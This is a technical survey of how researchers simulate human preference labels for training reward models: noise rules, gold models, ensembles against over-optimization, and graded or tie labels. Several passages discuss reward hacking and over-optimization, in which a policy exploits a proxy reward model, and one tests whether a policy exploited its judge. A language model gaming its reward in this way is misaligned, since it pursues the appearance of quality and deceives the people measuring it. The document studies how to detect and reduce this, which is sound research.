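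They justified the 25% rate by noting that human annotators typically agree on 60 to 75% of pairs. However, agreement rates are different from error rates. If two annotators each make independent errors on 25% of pairs, they agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them. An agreement rate of 75% would imply an error rate of only about 15%. Flipping 25% of labels therefore corresponds to annotators near the low end of the agreement range.

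The study tested whether several proxies are harder to over-optimize than one. The researchers trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, equal to a constant times the variance of the scores

With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% when the labels had no errors and by about 75% when some were flipped. The simple mean led to over-optimization only with flipped labels, and the two more cautious methods avoided it in both cases.

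The pattern was similar in reinforcement learning, where Coste and colleagues combined the ensembles with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The cautious ensembles needed only a small penalty to prevent over-optimization. With flipped labels, a single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. An experiment with only error-free labels would have understated the benefit of ensembles and made the mean look safer than it was.

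### Errors that depend on the score difference

Sun and colleagues used the third rule, sampling, in their comparison of more than 12,000 runs. Their simulated annotator chose the response with the higher gold score with probability σ(βΔ), where β sets annotation quality. The extended version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), justifies the rule with psychological research suggesting that people find similar options harder to tell apart. Across six values of β from 0.5 to 10, the error rate fell from 38% to 5%.

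The runs covered two sets of prompts, six language models that wrote the responses, different amounts of data and five random seeds. The reward models were small neural networks or decision-tree models that took a numerical representation of the text as input. This made thousands of runs practical, but the results may not apply to reward models that fine-tune a whole language model.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers. The classifiers predicted whether a response had won its comparison without using the other response as input, and their output before the final sigmoid served as the reward. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers lost less performance as errors increased. At β = 1, the default setting, the classifiers did better. Bradley–Terry models would probably have done better if the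 labels had always followed the higher gold score.

They also had the gold model compare responses to different prompts. This produced better reward models than the usual comparisons within a prompt, especially when a prompt's two responses had similar scores. The noise rule probably explains part of the gain. It makes labels nearly random when two responses have similar scores, and pairing responses from different prompts tends to widen the score difference. With a fixed flip rate, the labels of close pairs would have been no less reliable than the others.

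Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compared flipping and sampling. They also tested a third kind of noise, in which they added a normally distributed error to each gold score and then picked the response with the higher noisy score. They adjusted each kind of noise to produce the same error rate. The gold model had 11 billion parameters and the policy 770 million, and they trained the policy on the labels without a proxy reward model.

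The three kinds of noise did similar harm at equal error rates. When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the policy's win rate against its starting version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. A policy trained with 45% errors still beat its starting version more than half the time.

The differences appeared when the researchers removed pairs with close gold scores to clean the data. With sampled labels or noisy scores, this improved the policy even when it removed more than half the pairs. With flipped labels it did not help, because the remaining pairs contained the same proportion of errors. Researchers who tested only flipped labels could therefore wrongly conclude that this filtering is useless. However, the filter had an unrealistic advantage because it used the exact gold scores, which nobody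 has for human preferences.

When labels are sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate depends on both the temperature and how far apart the gold scores are. To reach 25% errors, Gao and colleagues needed a temperature of 1.25 for summaries and 0.75 for dialogue. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) sampled 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model at a temperature of 1, and 33.6% of them contradicted the gold ranking.

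Aouad and colleagues wanted to know how the best achievable gold score grows with the number of comparisons M. In their mathematical model, gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the average gain over the original policy is at most:

s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence from the original policy, and p is the probability that a response is relevant to a prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so a policy can gain no more than the expected advantage of the best relevant response among them. This limit is the same whether the labels are error-free or sampled.

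In their experiments with 0.6-billion-parameter proxies and best-of-n selection, the predicted growth with √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance with error-free labels and 95.1% with sampled ones. Growth with ln M fitted almost equally well in both cases, so the results support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than they support the square root.

### The Gemini-based simulator

Asghari and colleagues built their simulator from Gemini 1.5 Pro and used its sampled choices to train a much smaller policy and reward model, both of which started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The simulator sampled one choice between two responses for each of 200,000 training prompts. To evaluate a policy on 1,000 other prompts, the researchers averaged the simulator's preference probabilities instead of sampling choices, which kept sampling noise in the labels out of the results.

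The study tested ways of learning from fewer labels. Its most efficient method kept 100 variants of the reward model's final layers and selected for labeling the pair of responses on which the variants' predicted probabilities differed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched conventional training with 200,000.

The rule for turning gold scores into labels matters for this kind of method. In one example, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." An annotator that always picks the higher-scoring answer would prefer the same one every time, however small the difference. If the label were sampled instead, the choice would be nearly random if the gold scores were close. A method that asks about such pairs would then waste labels, as it probably would with people.

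An earlier study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), used a similar design, with a simulator based on Gemini Pro and the smaller Gemini Nano as the learner.

### Does a larger gold model imitate people better?

Researchers usually justify a large gold model by the complexity of human preferences. According to Coste and colleagues, these preferences are too complex for a neural network of finite size to capture fully. If the gold model is much larger than the proxy, the proxy likewise cannot copy it exactly. Asghari and colleagues chose a large simulator for the same reason, but they did not test this argument by repeating the experiment with a smaller one.

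Using a large gold model can prevent a proxy from copying it too easily, but size does not make the gold model's choices vary as people's do. AlpacaFarm provides partial evidence for this. GPT-4 was far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on its labels, yet those labels did not reproduce the over-optimization seen with human data. Dubois and colleagues suggest that a reward model can easily imitate a consistent annotator. Adding noise made the results more realistic without a larger annotator.

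*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents a training method that gives less weight to responses when a small change in the proxy could make training discourage them instead of encouraging them. The researchers switched the gold model from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model to GPT-4.1 Nano once the policies reached 2.8 billion parameters. They wanted a gold model more capable than the proxy, which was the same size as the policy. Changing the gold model in this way can complicate comparisons across sizes.

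On a summarization task, the new method raised the win rate from 21% to 60% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and from 64% to 72% for the 2.8-billion one. The study attributes the larger gains with small proxies to those proxies becoming inaccurate faster during training. That may be right, but the gold model changed along with the policy and proxy, so these results cannot separate the proxy's effect from the gold model's. A cleaner test would be to label the same pairs with gold models of several sizes and train the same proxies on each set of labels.

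### Family, training data and agreement with people

Size is only one way in which a gold model can resemble the models trained on its labels.

| Study | Gold model | Models trained on its labels | Same family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | LLaMA-based, 7 billion parameters | Pythia, 7 million to 1.3 billion | No |
| Gao and colleagues | T5, 11 billion | T5, 770 million | Yes |
| Asghari and colleagues | Based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma, 9 billion | Closely related |
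| Aouad and colleagues | Llama-based, 70 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 to 4 billion | No |

A gold model from a different family is less likely to share the proxies' errors, but it may still share some because developers train different families on much of the same public text.

Shared preference data can cause a similar problem. For their dialogue task, Gao and colleagues trained the gold model on a public preference dataset and the starting policy on the preferred responses from that dataset. The gold model had therefore learned to favour the same responses that the policy had learned to imitate. Overlap with the test pairs is a separate concern for the Skywork gold model that Liu and colleagues used in their graded-label experiment.

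A gold model should also agree reasonably well with people. Gao and colleagues collected earlier results in which reward models disagreed with human labels on 21 to 27% of pairs in a summarization dataset and about 36% in a Meta dataset covering helpfulness and safety. Some of this disagreement reflects inconsistency among the human annotators. Added noise lowers agreement further. If a gold model agrees with people 65% of the time, flipping 25% of its labels at random reduces agreement to about 58%. The flips do not change the preferences that the experiment treats as correct, so researchers need to measure agreement before adding noise.

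A second judge can show whether a result depends on the gold model. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used PairRM, a much smaller ranking model, to label data for an 8-billion-parameter policy, then evaluated the policy with both PairRM and GPT-4. If the policy had scored better with PairRM but worse with GPT-4, they would have concluded that it was exploiting PairRM. The study's main finding was that labelling the pairs the policy was least sure about worked better than labelling random pairs.

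## How human graded labels were used in training, 2023 to 2024

While researchers trained proxies on hard labels from gold models, language model developers collected finer labels from people. *RewardBench* (2024), which introduced a widely used test for reward models, describes win–loss–tie choices and graded scales as common ways to record a preference. The Bradley–Terry loss needs only the direction of a preference, so developers had to decide whether and how to use its strength.

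### The scales

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and marked the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Annotators had to choose a response even when they saw no difference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes nearly the same rating scale, with "marginally better" as the weakest grade.

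*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers scored pairs of responses from −3 to 3 for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset. Annotators could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid. The researchers left out a tie option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result. A score of 0 therefore means that annotators disagreed about which response was better, as when scores of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0.

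The researchers removed the zeros and the pairs with widely spread scores, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would predict. Much of that rise is automatic, because the filter removes disagreements.

UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, also contains graded scores, but they came from GPT-4, so they show how one model grades responses, not how people use a scale. GPT-4 also rated each response separately, which can hide a preference between two responses with the same rating. Human ratings have this problem too. When HelpSteer2's annotators rated two responses equally helpful, they still consistently preferred one in direct comparisons in 45.5% of cases.

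### Most preferences are weak

Before the zeros were removed from HelpSteer2, about 22% of pairs had an average score of 0, another 33% had a slight preference, and only about 45% had a preference of "better" or "much better".

*Llama 2* also reports that the share of "negligibly better" labels rose dramatically over the weekly batches, because Meta's models improved and annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses. Those labels are hard to predict. Meta's final reward model for helpfulness matched the annotator on 54.7% of "negligibly better" pairs, compared with 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs and 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs. Its overall accuracy was 63.2%, below the 66% or so that an equal mix of the four grades would have given, so the test set was weighted towards the weaker grades.

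The scores of trained reward models show a similar pattern. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on one set of human preferences and averaged the difference they gave between the scores of the two responses in each pair. In one example, a user asks for help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average difference was 0.0027, yet the dataset labels one response as chosen and the other as rejected.

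### What Llama 3 left out

Llama 3's developers trained on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better", treated those two grades alike, and discarded pairs with similar responses. The same rule would discard more than half the pairs in HelpSteer2.

Liu and colleagues begin their argument for graded labels with this example. Discarding weak preferences wastes comparisons that annotators have already made, and merging the strong grades removes the distinction between them.

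The developers had a reason to discard the weak pairs, however, since a hard label on a nearly even pair is often little better than random. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, measured the harm in direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and paired the two with the closest scores to make a tied pair, labeling the higher-scoring one as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to the clear ones in training made the translations worse, and a similar test on summaries gave the same result. Weak pairs may still be useful if the loss treats them differently.

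### Margins, weights and soft labels

Developers tried three changes to the loss. In the formulas below, d is the chosen response's score minus the other response's score.

- Margin (Llama 2): loss = −ln σ(d − m). The margin m is larger for stronger preferences. Meta tried a small version, with margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades, and a large one, with 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- Weight (HelpSteer2): loss = −w · ln σ(d). The weight w is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times.
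- Soft label (Apple's 2024 models): loss = −q · ln σ(d) − (1 − q) · ln σ(−d). The target probability q depends on the grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values.

Suppose an annotator marks the first response "slightly better" and the reward model currently scores the two responses 2 and 1, so the gap d is 1. A negative slope means training widens the gap.

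| Method | Setting for "slightly better" | Loss | Slope | Slope if the label were the strongest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | None | 0.31 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Llama 3's rule | Pair discarded | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Large margin | m = 1 | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Weight | w = 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| Soft label | q = 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

The margin pushes this pair's rewards apart almost twice as hard as an ordinary hard label would. It never pushes less than a hard label, because the lowest margin is 0. Weighting makes a slight preference count for less than a strong one, but it doesn't limit how far the gap can grow. Only the soft label sets a limit, because its loss is lowest at d = 1.10, where the predicted probability is 0.75. It would narrow a gap of 2, while the other losses would keep widening it.

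Apple's developers used a similar approach the following year. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained with a preference loss like the previous version's and regularized with grades for individual responses.

All three methods depend on numbers that developers choose by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* argues that the methods include no model of how people assign grades, so developers have no principled way to decide whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one. It proposes ordinal regression, which learns the boundaries between grades from the data.

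### Llama 2's test of the margin

Meta trained three versions of the helpfulness reward model, one with no margin, one with the small margin and one with the large margin, and measured how often each agreed with annotators.

| Label | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
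| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The overall gain was half a percentage point at most. The largest improvement was on pairs that the reward model already handled best, which Meta considered the most important for improving the chat model. But the margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, especially when it was large. *Llama 2* warns that this could matter because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. Llama 3's developers later dropped the margin after finding that it helped less as the amount of data grew.

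### Giving ties their own probability

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added one by assuming that judges cannot perceive very small differences. A judge perceives the true difference d plus some random error, and declares a tie if the result is within a threshold α of zero. This resembles B-Pref's Equal annotator, with noise added to the reward difference. The probabilities are:

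P(first better) = σ(d − α)

P(second better) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(first better) − P(second better)

Papers often use θ = e^α as the extra parameter. At θ = 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues set θ to 3, so two equally good responses tie half the time. If d = 1, the first response wins about 47.5% of the time, the second wins 11%, and they tie 41.5% of the time.

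Training maximizes the probability of the annotator's label. A tie pulls the two scores together. A win gives the loss −ln σ(d − α), which is Llama 2's margin loss with the same margin for every win.

Chen and colleagues used this model in DPO, and also tried a 1970 alternative by Roger Davidson that calculates ties differently. With either model, adding tied pairs to the training data did not cause the loss of quality they had seen in ordinary DPO. The tied pairs also kept the policy closer to its starting point. This is good evidence that developers need not discard ties, but it does not show that including them produces a better policy.

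### The case that forced choices distort rewards

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, argue that ignoring ties makes reward models underestimate how much better one response is. They assume that people follow the Rao–Kupper model and that, when forced to choose, they pick at random between responses they consider tied. In the example with θ = 3 and d = 1, half of the ties go to the first response, which therefore wins about 68% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model would infer a difference of 0.77 from that share, although the true difference is 1. For general θ, the learned difference is:

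d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

The error always shrinks the gap, by at most ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), or 0.51 when θ = 3, and more data does not remove the error.

They designed a correction for datasets without ties and tested it with DPO on a public set of human preferences. With a 160-million-parameter model, test accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5, the best of three settings. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model at that setting. Its responses beat those of ordinary DPO in 56% of comparisons with a winner according to one language model judge, and 54% according to another. The theory alone cannot explain the gain in accuracy, since shrinking the gap between two responses' scores does not change which is higher. The correction must also have changed how the model learned from limited data.

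No human-labelled dataset with ties was available, so two language models labelled which pairs in the same dataset were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one labelled 847 as ties and the other 3,553. The tie model's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties in the training data and was clearest when every pair was a tie. Training only on ties strongly favours the tie model, because ordinary DPO then learns only from winners that a language model judged no better than the losers.

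The assumption of random choice is also doubtful. HelpSteer2's annotators often agreed on which of two responses they preferred, even when they had rated the two equally helpful. This suggests that a forced choice can reveal a real preference, although an equal rating is not quite a tie.

### Does a reward model need to predict ties?

Liu and colleagues consider the tie model unnecessary. They argue that predicting a draw is useful in football because a draw has consequences, but a reward model only has to guide the later training of a language model, so it needs to capture the general direction of people's preferences. They also object that θ needs tuning and that the tie model covers only three outcomes. By their count, a five-level version would need three such parameters. Their own method enters a tie as 0.5 in the usual loss and extends to any number of levels without extra parameters,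 although someone still has to choose the label value for "slightly better".

The two sides also disagree about what a reward model should learn. On average, a label of 0.5 has the same effect on the loss as splitting ties at random. If people really followed the Rao–Kupper model, a reward model trained with the method of Liu and colleagues would therefore also learn 0.77 in the example above. Liu, Ge and Zhu would call this an error because they want to recover the hidden reward difference, but it is the right answer for Liu and colleagues, whose target is the share of people who prefer the first response. The choice of target makes no difference to best-of-n selection if the reward model learns it exactly, since both targets rank the responses in the same order. It could matter in reinforcement learning, where the size of a reward can affect training.

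### No human labels for the same pairs on several scales

None of this work could isolate the effect of finer human labels, because people did not label the same pairs separately at two, three and five levels in any of these datasets. Llama 2, Llama 3 and HelpSteer2 differed in their prompts, responses and annotators as well as their scales. HelpSteer2 had two kinds of label for each pair, but one came from rating each response and the other from comparing them, so the question annotators answered changed along with the scale.

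Llama 2's margin test used the same pairs throughout, but it compared ways of using one set of grades. A gain of half a point could mean that the grades contained little useful information, or that the margin was a poor way to use it.

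## Producing two-, three- and five-level labels from one oracle score

To compare label scales on identical pairs, Liu and colleagues replaced the annotators with a gold reward model. They computed one oracle probability for each pair and generated the labels for every scale from that number. They posted the method in November 2024 and published it at ICML in July 2025. It has five steps:

1. Score both responses with the gold model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2.
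2. Subtract the second score from the first and divide the result by the temperature T, which they set to 20/3.
3. Apply the sigmoid to get the oracle probability p.
4. Find the two neighbouring levels on the label scale, meaning the nearest one below p and the nearest one above it.
5. Draw one of these two levels at random, with probabilities that make the expected label equal to p.

The binary scale has the levels 0 and 1, the three-level scale adds 0.5, and the five-level scale also adds 0.2 and 0.8. Only the last two steps depend on the scale. For comparison, the researchers also trained proxies using the oracle probabilities as soft labels.

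### One pair on three scales

If r₁ and r₂ are the gold scores of the two responses, the first three steps amount to:

p = σ((r₁ − r₂) / T)

Suppose the gold model scores the first response 5 points above the second. With T = 1, the oracle probability is σ(5), or 0.993. With T = 20/3, the scaled difference is 0.75 and the probability is 0.679, which means about two-thirds of the simulated population prefers the first response.

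For the last two steps, let a be the neighbouring level below p and b the one above it. The general formula is:

P(label = b) = (p − a) / (b − a)

P(label = a) = (b − p) / (b − a)

The closer p is to a level, the more often the rule draws that level. If p falls exactly on a level, the pair always gets that label. The expected label, which is the sum of each level times its probability, is (ab − ap + bp − ab) / (b − a), which simplifies to p. It therefore equals the oracle probability on any scale that runs from 0 to 1.

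On the binary scale, a is 0 and b is 1, so the label is 1 with probability p. This is ordinary sampling from the Bradley–Terry model, as in the simulator of Asghari and colleagues. On the three-level scale, the formula becomes a short algorithm:

- If p is at least 0.5, the label is 1 with probability 2p − 1 and otherwise 0.5.
- If p is below 0.5, the label is 0.5 with probability 2p and otherwise 0.

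The table applies the formula to the pair with p = 0.679.

| Scale | Neighbouring levels | Label probabilities | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0 and 1 | 1 with probability 0.679, 0 with 0.321 | 0.679 + 0 = 0.679 |
| Three levels | 0.5 and 1 | 1 with probability 0.358, 0.5 with 0.642 | 0.358 + 0.321 = 0.679 |
| Five levels | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.8 with probability 0.597, 0.5 with 0.403 | 0.478 + 0.201 = 0.679 |

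The comparison between scales is fair because the average label is the same on all three. With cross-entropy loss, what a proxy learns from a very large number of similar pairs depends only on their average label. Here that average is 0.679, which equals σ(0.75), so the loss on every scale is lowest when the proxy's scores differ by 0.75. With unlimited data the scales would all lead to the same rewards, so a finer scale can help only by making the labels less random when data are limited.

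Liu and colleagues call the equality between the expected label and the oracle probability "marginal unbiasedness". For binary labels it is the usual Bradley–Terry assumption. They defend it for finer labels from people by appealing to the wisdom of the crowd. Their lay summary cites "Vox Populi", Francis Galton's 1907 article about a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the crowd's guesses centred very close to the true weight. The analogy is imperfect because annotators may each understand "slightly better" differently, whereas Galton's crowd guessed in pounds, which have a fixed meaning. In the simulation, marginal unbiasedness holds by construction.

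### Rounding and fixed thresholds

Researchers in numerical computing use the same drawing rule, which they call stochastic rounding, to store numbers with fewer digits. *Improved stochastic rounding* (2020) gives the example of 0.4, which becomes 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, so the average is still 0.4. *Non-asymptotic moment bounds for random variables rounded to non-uniformly spaced sets* (2020) proves that the levels do not have to be evenly spaced. The five-level scale depends on this because its steps are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

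Rounding p to the nearest level would be simpler because it needs no random numbers, and the individual labels would be more accurate. *Climate Modelling in Low-Precision* (2021), which compares stochastic rounding with rounding to the nearest value in weather and climate simulations, notes that the stochastic error is always at least as large and its maximum is twice as large. On the five-level scale, rounding to the nearest level would always label the example pair 0.8, an error of 0.121. The random draw has an average error of 0.144.

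However, rounding makes the same error every time, while the errors of repeated random draws cancel out. Each pair usually gets only one draw, so in practice the errors have to cancel out across similar pairs during training.

Drawing the label at random can still leave a bias. *The Positive Effects of Stochastic Rounding in Numerical Algorithms* (2022) shows that rounding up or down with equal probability is biased. The table gives the average label for the example pair under each rule.

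| Scale | Draw in proportion to distance | Fair coin between neighbours | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.679 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Three levels | 0.679 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Five levels | 0.679 | 0.65 | 0.8 |

Rounding to the nearest level would make the pair look certain on the binary scale, tied on the three-level scale and fairly clear on the five-level scale. A proxy trained on many such pairs would learn a score difference of 0 from three-level labels and 1.39 from five-level labels, while binary labels would set no limit on the difference. Changing the scale in an experiment with rounded labels would therefore also change the preference the proxy learns. The 2022 over-optimization study used this rounding rule for its binary labels.

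Rounding to the nearest level is the same as setting fixed thresholds on the gold score difference. With T = 20/3, every pair with a difference below 7.3 points would be a tie on the three-level scale. On the five-level scale, the label would be 0.5 below 4.1 points, 0.8 from 4.1 to 14.6 points, and 1 above that. Researchers can put the thresholds elsewhere, as Lee and colleagues did when they set the size of a tie in B-Pref, but pairs within the same band still get the same label. A proxy trained on the three-level labels would learn to give equal scores to responses 2 points apart and to responses 7 points apart, no matter how many pairs it was trained on. *Climate Modelling in Low-Precision* describes a similar problem called stagnation, in which a running total stops growing because the program always rounds small additions down.

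Thresholds may nonetheless be closer to how people grade. The drawing rule needs the exact value of p, which an annotator does not know. Someone who sees little difference between two responses will probably call them equal, without deliberately randomizing. *Beyond Binary Preferences* builds on this idea with an ordered logit model, a standard model for ordered categories. In this model, a grade falls below a threshold ζ with probability σ(ζ − d), where d is the reward difference.

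Two thresholds at −1.10 and 1.10 give the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3. For d = 0.75, the model gives a 41% chance that the annotator prefers the first response, a 45% chance of a tie and a 14% chance that the annotator prefers the second. Coded as 1, 0.5 and 0, these labels would average 0.639 instead of 0.679. That would bias a proxy trained with the loss of Liu and colleagues, which treats the label as a probability. The training method in *Beyond Binary Preferences* avoids this bias because it never converts the grades to probabilities.

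### Four values for "slightly better"

Liu and colleagues used 0.8 for "slightly better" and 0.2 for "slightly worse" in their experiment, but they use 0.75 and 0.25 in their discussion of label scales, 70% in their conclusion, and 60% in the lay summary. The table shows how each value would change the labels for the pair with p = 0.679.

| Value | Where it appears | Labels for the example pair | Gold score difference that always gets this label |
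|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Experiment | 0.8 in 60% of draws, 0.5 in 40% | 9.2 |
| 0.75 | Discussion of label scales | 0.75 in 72%, 0.5 in 28% | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | Conclusion | 0.7 in 90%, 0.5 in 10% | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | Lay summary | 0.6 in 80%, 1 in 20% | 2.7 |

In the simulation, any of these values gives an average of 0.679, because the drawing rule adjusts how often it uses each level. The value affects only how much individual labels vary.

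With human annotators, the wrong value would cause a lasting bias. Suppose people choose "slightly better" when about 60% of the population would agree with them, but researchers enter the grade as 0.8. A proxy would learn a score difference of 1.39 from these pairs instead of the correct 0.41. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators what percentage each grade stands for. The simulation cannot show whether people would follow such an instruction accurately.

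### Why the temperature was 20/3

Liu and colleagues raised the temperature because the oracle probabilities at T = 1 clustered near 1. The gold model's training probably explains much of this clustering. Its developer, Skywork, trained it on about 80,000 public preference pairs, and Liu and colleagues labelled pairs from the same collection. Training on hard labels would have kept widening the score differences on those pairs.

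They also pointed out that datasets with human ratings, such as HelpSteer2, contain many weak preferences. Labels that almost always expressed near-certainty would look very different. A further, practical reason was that they needed about half the three-level labels to be ties for a planned experiment on the effect of ties in the training data.

The effect of the temperature is easiest to see with the same 5-point difference throughout.

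| T | Oracle probability | Binary label favours the lower-scoring response | Three-level label is a tie | Five-level label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1 in 97% of draws, 0.8 in 3% |
| 3 | 0.841 | 16% | 32% | 1 in 21%, 0.8 in 79% |
| 20/3 | 0.679 | 32% | 64% | 0.8 in 60%, 0.5 in 40% |
| 20 | 0.562 | 44% | 88% | 0.8 in 21%, 0.5 in 79% |

At T = 1, nearly every label for this pair is 1 on all three scales, so the scales barely differ. At T = 20, the binary labels are nearly random and most three-level labels are ties, so a proxy would need far more data to learn which response is better. The temperature therefore affects how large an advantage graded labels can show, and a result at T = 20/3 does not establish the size of that advantage at T = 2.

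Other papers make the same adjustment under different names. *ResponseRank* (2025), which studies how to learn preference strength from signals such as annotators' response times, calls it the "choice temperature" when generating artificial data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* uses a constant β = 1/T, so T = 20/3 corresponds to β = 0.15. This is well below that paper's default of 1, though different gold models score on different scales.

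*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested how the simulated annotator's temperature, T, affects a method that uses preferences to correct a faulty reward function. An annotator who was right about a pair 90% of the time at T = 1 was right only 75% of the time at T = 2. In a small grid-based simulation, the method did as well at T = 1.1 as at T = 1, but worse at T = 2.

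### Setting the temperature by an average

The three-level rule produces a tie with probability 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of preferring the higher-scoring response. The share of ties across a dataset is therefore twice the average of 1 − p, so the target of half ties requires an average p of 0.75. At T = 20/3, a single pair has p = 0.75 when its gold scores differ by 7.3 points.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), the researchers simulated preferences between imagined sequences of behaviour after rescaling the true reward function so that the mean preference probability under the Bradley–Terry model was 0.9. If Liu and colleagues had used that target, only 20% of their three-level labels would have been ties.

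An average target is easier to carry over to another gold model than a fixed temperature T. Skywork's model card lists scores for two answers to a word problem in which Jane divides nine apples equally with her two siblings. One answer is three apples each, which is correct, and the other is 4.5, which leaves Jane out of the count. The 27-billion-parameter gold model scores them 0.5625 and −8.5, a difference of about 9.1. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scores them 13.6875 and −9.1875, a difference of about 22.9. At T = 20/3, the oracle probabilities are 0.80 for the larger model and 0.97 for the smaller one. The smaller model would need a temperature of nearly 17 to give 0.80 on this question.

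The apple problem also shows a drawback of a high temperature. Few people who checked the arithmetic would prefer 4.5 apples each, yet with the larger model at T = 20/3, one in five binary labels would favour that answer. Using a single high temperature for the whole dataset makes disagreement about taste more realistic, but it also creates disagreement about simple facts.

A single temperature also cannot correct a gold model that is confident about the wrong pairs. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, this gold model's average probabilities were 0.84 for pairs with a clear winner and 0.76 for ties. If one pair of each kind had those probabilities at T = 1, they would fall to 0.56 and 0.54 at T = 20/3, and both pairs would look like weak preferences. A better check on the temperature would be to compare the oracle probabilities with the votes of several annotators on the same pairs, separately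 for factual questions and matters of taste.

### Which response comes first

Liu and colleagues recorded each pair as the chosen response against the rejected one, so every recorded oracle probability is at least 0.5. The three-level scale therefore produces only the labels 0.5 and 1, and the five-level scale only 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Neither scale produces 0 or 0.2, although the binary scale does produce zeros.

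The wording is unclear about how they decided which response was the chosen one. They may have kept the dataset's original order, in which case the gold model must have agreed with the dataset on every recorded pair. Or they may have used the gold scores to reorder or filter the pairs. Liu and colleagues' code repository includes a script that downloads the dataset and adds the gold model's annotations, but the instructions do not explain how it orders the responses.

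High agreement would be unsurprising because the gold model was trained on this collection. Skywork had also filtered the collection's adversarial examples from WildGuard, a safety dataset. It trained a reward model on the other sources, then kept only the WildGuard pairs in which that model scored the chosen response higher. But this filter covered only one source and used an earlier model, so the final gold model may still disagree with some labels in the collection.

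Swapping the two responses does not change the loss if researchers also replace p with 1 − p and the label z with 1 − z, so the order makes no difference to training. The drawing rule is unaffected too, because the levels on each scale are symmetric around 0.5. A reward model also scores each response separately, so it cannot learn to favour whichever comes first, as a prompted judge that sees both responses might.

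It matters whether the gold model or the original dataset determines the preferred response. If researchers keep the dataset's order and record only the size of the gold score difference, the label takes its direction from the dataset and its strength from the gold model. When the two disagree about which response is better, the label does not match the gold model's preference.

### Finer labels and fewer contradictions

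When 0.5 is one of the levels, the drawing rule never produces a label that favours the response the gold model scored lower. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding of Liu and colleagues. If p is above 0.5, both neighbouring levels are at least 0.5, so the label either favours the higher-scoring response or is a tie. The same reasoning applies in reverse when p is below 0.5. Binary labels have no 0.5 level, and for the example pair they favour the lower-scoring response 32% of the time.

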